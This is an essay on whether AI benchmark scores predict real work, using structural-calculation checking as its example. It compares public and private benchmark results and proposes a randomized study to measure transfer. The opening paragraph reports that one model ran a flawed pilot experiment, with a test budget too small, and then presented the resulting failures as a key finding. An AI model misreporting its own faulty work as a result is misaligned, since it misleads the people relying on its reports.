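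In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, and the criteria that the models met may have been the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too small a text budget for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. This mistake might lose only a few marks under a rubric, but it makes the finding worthless. The engineering equivalent would be a laboratory report that presents a fault in the testing machine as a defect in the concrete.

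*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the follow-up in November, gives the clearest case of an index failing to predict results at work. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, but on Epoch's own tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six recent models tested met Epoch's standard on any task.

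The 17-point gap is informative but imprecise. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 32 points. A month earlier, the index and the tasks had agreed quite well, with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra close together on both. The finding that models failed every task also depends partly on which tasks were kept. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

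The Remote Labor Index comes closer to engineering because its freelance projects include CAD and architecture. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The same model scored 34.9% on *PLE* and 78.6% on Mercor's version of the public GDPval tasks. All three tests use realistic assignments, but their scoring rules differ too much for one score to substitute for another. None of the scores gives the share of a particular firm's jobs that the model could complete.

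### The case for trusting benchmarks

Benchmarks have a better record than these results suggest. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress despite their faults.

A test can rank models correctly even if its scores overstate how accurate they will be on new data. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11–14 points, but the models that had done best on the old set generally did best on the new one. Anyone who had used the old scores to choose a model would generally have chosen well, although the model would have made more mistakes than expected.

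Scores on different tests of language models also tend to rise together. EngiBench's structured problems were a useful guide to its open-ended ones, and in Yang and Wang's study, the models that solved more problems tended to reject more impossible ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index even predicts the order on *PLE*, at least for the four models that have an index score in Mantell and Stewart's October summary:

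| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best *PLE* score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 48.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 157 | 28.2% |

Four models is a very small sample, but the agreement is striking because the general index doesn't test engineering. A firm that knew only that index would have been right to choose one of the top two models over Gemini 3.8 Flash.

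Defenders of benchmarks can also point out that people take imperfect tests. An engineering licensing exam has short questions with stated assumptions and one right answer each, and nobody expects a pass to guarantee good judgement. Yet licensing boards find the exams useful. It would be unfair to reject a benchmark for faults that society accepts in an exam.

People are not a perfect standard either. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), 12 junior accountants completed simplified versions of tasks from Mercor's accounting test. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 made 20 attempts across four tasks, scoring 100% on every attempt and finishing each in under ten minutes. The study is small, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that its tests matter, but the difference is too large to dismiss. If junior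 engineers miss a third of the serious errors in a calculation, a model that misses a fifth could make buildings safer, even though neither is good enough to work alone.

### Where the rankings stop helping

The argument about rankings is strongest when the models differ a lot and weakest among the leaders, as Mercor's results for GDPval show. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, took their tasks from the work of professionals with 14 years' experience on average. Mercor wrote an extended set of similar tasks, kept it private and tested five models on both:

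| Model | Public tasks | Private extension |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model scored lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, by between 13 and 27 points, and Fable 5 moved from last place to first. The rank correlation between the public and private scores is −0.2. Much of the change in order is noise, because four of the public scores are within 1.5 points of one another, too close to rank those models. Fable 5's rise is harder to explain, though the other models may have been more familiar with the public tasks, or the private tasks may happen to suit it. Fable 5 also beat Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index, by 15.8% to 8.3%, which matches their order on the private tasks but not on the public ones.

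The best model also depends on the field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. (The index later gave both models slightly higher scores.) A firm that writes control software would have picked the wrong model if it had relied on the overall score. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip and hardware design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2, while Epoch found the reverse on its own tasks. They too found GPT-6.2 Astra poor at software engineering.

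*PLE* gives an example closer to structural work. Fable 5 scored narrowly higher than Opus 5 on both HLE and the private GDPval tasks, but its best *PLE* score was almost 8 points lower than Opus 5's. This happened even though *PLE* filtered nearly half of its tasks against Opus 5, which should have lowered Opus 5's score.

The firm can use a ranking to choose which model to try first. But even a perfect ranking isn't enough to decide whether to rely on a model to check structural calculations, because the best of 14 models may still miss too many serious errors. The firm needs an absolute error rate on its own kind of work to decide how much human checking to keep.

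The comparison with licensing exams is similarly limited, because a short exam leaves more unknown about a model than about a graduate engineer. In the United States, an engineer usually needs an accredited degree and about four years of supervised experience as well as the exam, so the licensing decision doesn't depend on the exam alone. The exam also relies on abilities that normally go together in people. Someone who can analyse a two-span beam has almost certainly learned that a gauge reading can be wrong, but a model can have the first ability without the second.

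### A study that would measure transfer

A direct test would use real calculations from finished projects. Some firms have records of errors found in later checks or during construction. Serious errors are rare, so researchers would also have to plant realistic ones, such as an outdated floor load or a connection that nobody designed. They would randomly assign each calculation to an engineer working alone, an engineer with a model, or a model alone. Senior engineers who didn't know which group produced a report would decide which errors each report identified and how serious the missed ones were. The study would also record false alarms and hours spent.

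It would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing two detection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

serious errors. For rates of 80% and 90%, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or 196 errors per group. If the researchers planted no errors and 5% of the calculations had one, each group would need almost 4,000 calculations. Planting errors makes the study affordable, at the price of some realism, because people may not plant the mistakes that designers actually make. False alarm rates should come from calculations without planted errors, in roughly the proportion a firm would see.

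A study of whether benchmark scores predict these results needs many models as well as many errors. Researchers would run each model on the same calculations and compare its detection rate with its published scores. With ten models, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.92, so the scores could be nearly useless as predictors or excellent. Including older and weaker models would widen the range of scores and probably raise the correlation, so the study should also report how well the scores rank the leading models that a firm might buy.

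The last stage would follow the engineers and models on live projects and record the errors found afterwards. This would take years, and models change every few months. As a practical compromise, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* suggests choosing a set of real work tasks and repeating them regularly with new models. Its author tried this with his own job in February 2026. Every attempt failed, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade, as Hong and colleagues report. The closest equivalent in building engineering is *Buildrix*, with its eight completed projects.

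An engineering firm could start by testing a model on old calculations from its own archive that contain known serious errors. If the model caught the errors in all 60 of 60 such calculations, the firm could be 95% confident that the true miss rate for errors of that kind was below about 5%. A single miss would raise that limit to nearly 8%. The firm would also need to run the model on sound calculations, because a model that flagged everything would catch all 60 errors too.
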